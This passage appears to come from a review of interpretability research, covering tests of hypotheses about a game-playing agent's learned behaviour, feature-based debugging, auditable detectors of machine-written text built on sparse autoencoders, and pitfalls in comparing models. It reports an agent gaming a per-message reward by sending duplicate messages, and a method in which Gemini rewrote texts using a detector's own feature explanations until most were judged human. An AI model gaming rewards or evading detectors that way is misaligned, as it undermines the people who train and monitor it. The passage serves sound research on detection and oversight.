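Experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but few of those hypotheses passed. One reason may be that the excerpts had only 250 tokens. A hypothesis about offering peace while secretly planning an attack is hard to apply to so little text.

The test also favors hypotheses about easily recognized behavior. For a hypothesis that a behavior increased, the researchers paired a late excerpt that contained the behavior with a random early one. Suppose 5 percent of excerpts contain royal titles throughout training. The hypothesis that titles become more common is false, but a judge that has read it will pick the excerpt with the titles and nearly always be right. Passing therefore shows that the judge can recognize the behavior, not that the behavior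 increased. For the features, the evidence of an increase is their correlation with the training step. The average improvement in accuracy also shows no advantage for features. It was 8.3 points for hypotheses from summaries and 8.0 for those from features with the chosen excerpts, and 8.3 and 7.0 when the researchers drew both excerpts at random.

Yan and colleagues also gave the task to 32 people, using 18 hypotheses. People were more accurate with eight of the hypotheses than without one, and less accurate with the other ten. The 12 hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 points on average, and seven of them helped. The six from summaries lowered it by about 17 points on average, and only one helped. The best hypothesis, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 points. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly negotiates in foreign languages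 lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language.

These individual results are very uncertain. People gave some of the 277 answers without a hypothesis, which leaves roughly eight answers per hypothesis and a margin of error of about 35 points. The study also measures every published change against the same baseline of about 48 percent, although some pairs of excerpts were probably easier than others. It does show that expert approval is a poor substitute for a test of usefulness.

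In another experiment, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, or 14.2 percent, with a reported p-value of 0.006. That value is consistent with 20 games per condition, but the paper describes only ten. With ten games, and if the published margins are standard deviations, the p-value is about 0.05. The researchers also did not compare the hypotheses with ordinary strategy advice, which the model could have written without any training data.

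The features were perhaps most useful for debugging. The agent earned a small reward for each message, and one feature showed that it had started sending duplicates. While checking this, the researchers noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. In a second training run, which failed to improve, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game stayed flat. In the successful run, the same feature began to change at step 6, three steps before the rewards of the two runs diverged. Two runs are too few to estimate how reliably a flat feature predicts that a run will fail.

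### Telling machine-written text from human text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) build a detector whose decisions people can inspect. They name the features in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They then keep only the features whose names predict their activations well, and fit a logistic regression to those features.

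The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for detecting machine-written text. COLING and RAID are collections of human-written and machine-written texts. The detectors were trained on part of COLING, and the last two columns give scores on texts from different sources.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
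| Features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar properties | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The fine-tuned model is the most accurate on familiar texts, but it loses much of its accuracy on the COLING test, and so does the detector that uses its features. Accuracy drops much less with features of the original Gemma, for which the researchers had adjusted only the autoencoder to the training texts. Fine-tuning may make the model rely on quirks of the training data.

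All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on academic peer reviews, which made Dugan and colleagues suspicious. Many of the strongest features were tiny details, such as a certain use of colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Human reviewers more often began sentences with "I" or used the word "seems". A formatting quirk may be typical of GPT-4o or may come from the prompt that the dataset's creators used. Generating new reviews with different prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

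The names can also mislead an auditor. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a feature named "academic review feedback or peer review decisions", which was active in 96,612 machine-written reviews and 229 human ones. Every text in the dataset is a peer review, so the name fits all of them and doesn't explain why the feature was more common in the machine-written ones. Yet the name passed the check with a high score. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks favor names that are too broad. In an informal test, about half of the names they examined had this problem to some degree.

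The features affect the detector's decisions. Gemini received a list of the active features and rewrote machine-written texts to remove them. After three rounds, the detector's verdict changed to "human" for 60 to 100 percent of the texts. A simple request to make the text sound human changed the verdict for at most 8.7 percent. Anyone who can see the detector's explanations could use them in the same way to avoid detection.

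### Outputs, mechanisms and unfair comparisons

A description of a model's outputs doesn't explain what produced them. Grok 4 may ask for more context because of its training data, its reward model or a hidden system prompt, and its answers look the same in each case. The features can't distinguish these causes, because they describe how Llama represents the text, not how Grok 4 wrote it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of two models directly, but this requires both models' activations, and outsiders don't have Grok 4's. A feature found inside a model is also only a candidate explanation until someone changes it and observes the effect.

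Differences in answer length can make models with the same habits look different. Suppose a feature activates at random on one token in 1,000. It will be active somewhere in 18 percent of answers with 200 tokens and 45 percent of answers with 600 tokens. Annotation has a similar problem because a longer answer has more room for a disclaimer or an offer of help. Comparing answers of similar length or including length in the regression avoids this.

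Using the same prompts controls for topic, but this isn't possible when the texts come from each model's own users, who may ask about different things. Using the same prompts also isn't enough in a game. If an agent learns to survive longer and conquer more territory, its later messages may mention empires because it controls more territory. A researcher could check this by comparing messages from similar positions on the board.

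Whether to control for format depends on the question. GPT-OSS-120B does tend to use tables, and someone choosing a chatbot may care about that. Someone who wants to know whether two models give different advice should convert all the answers to plain text, then run the comparison again on new prompts.
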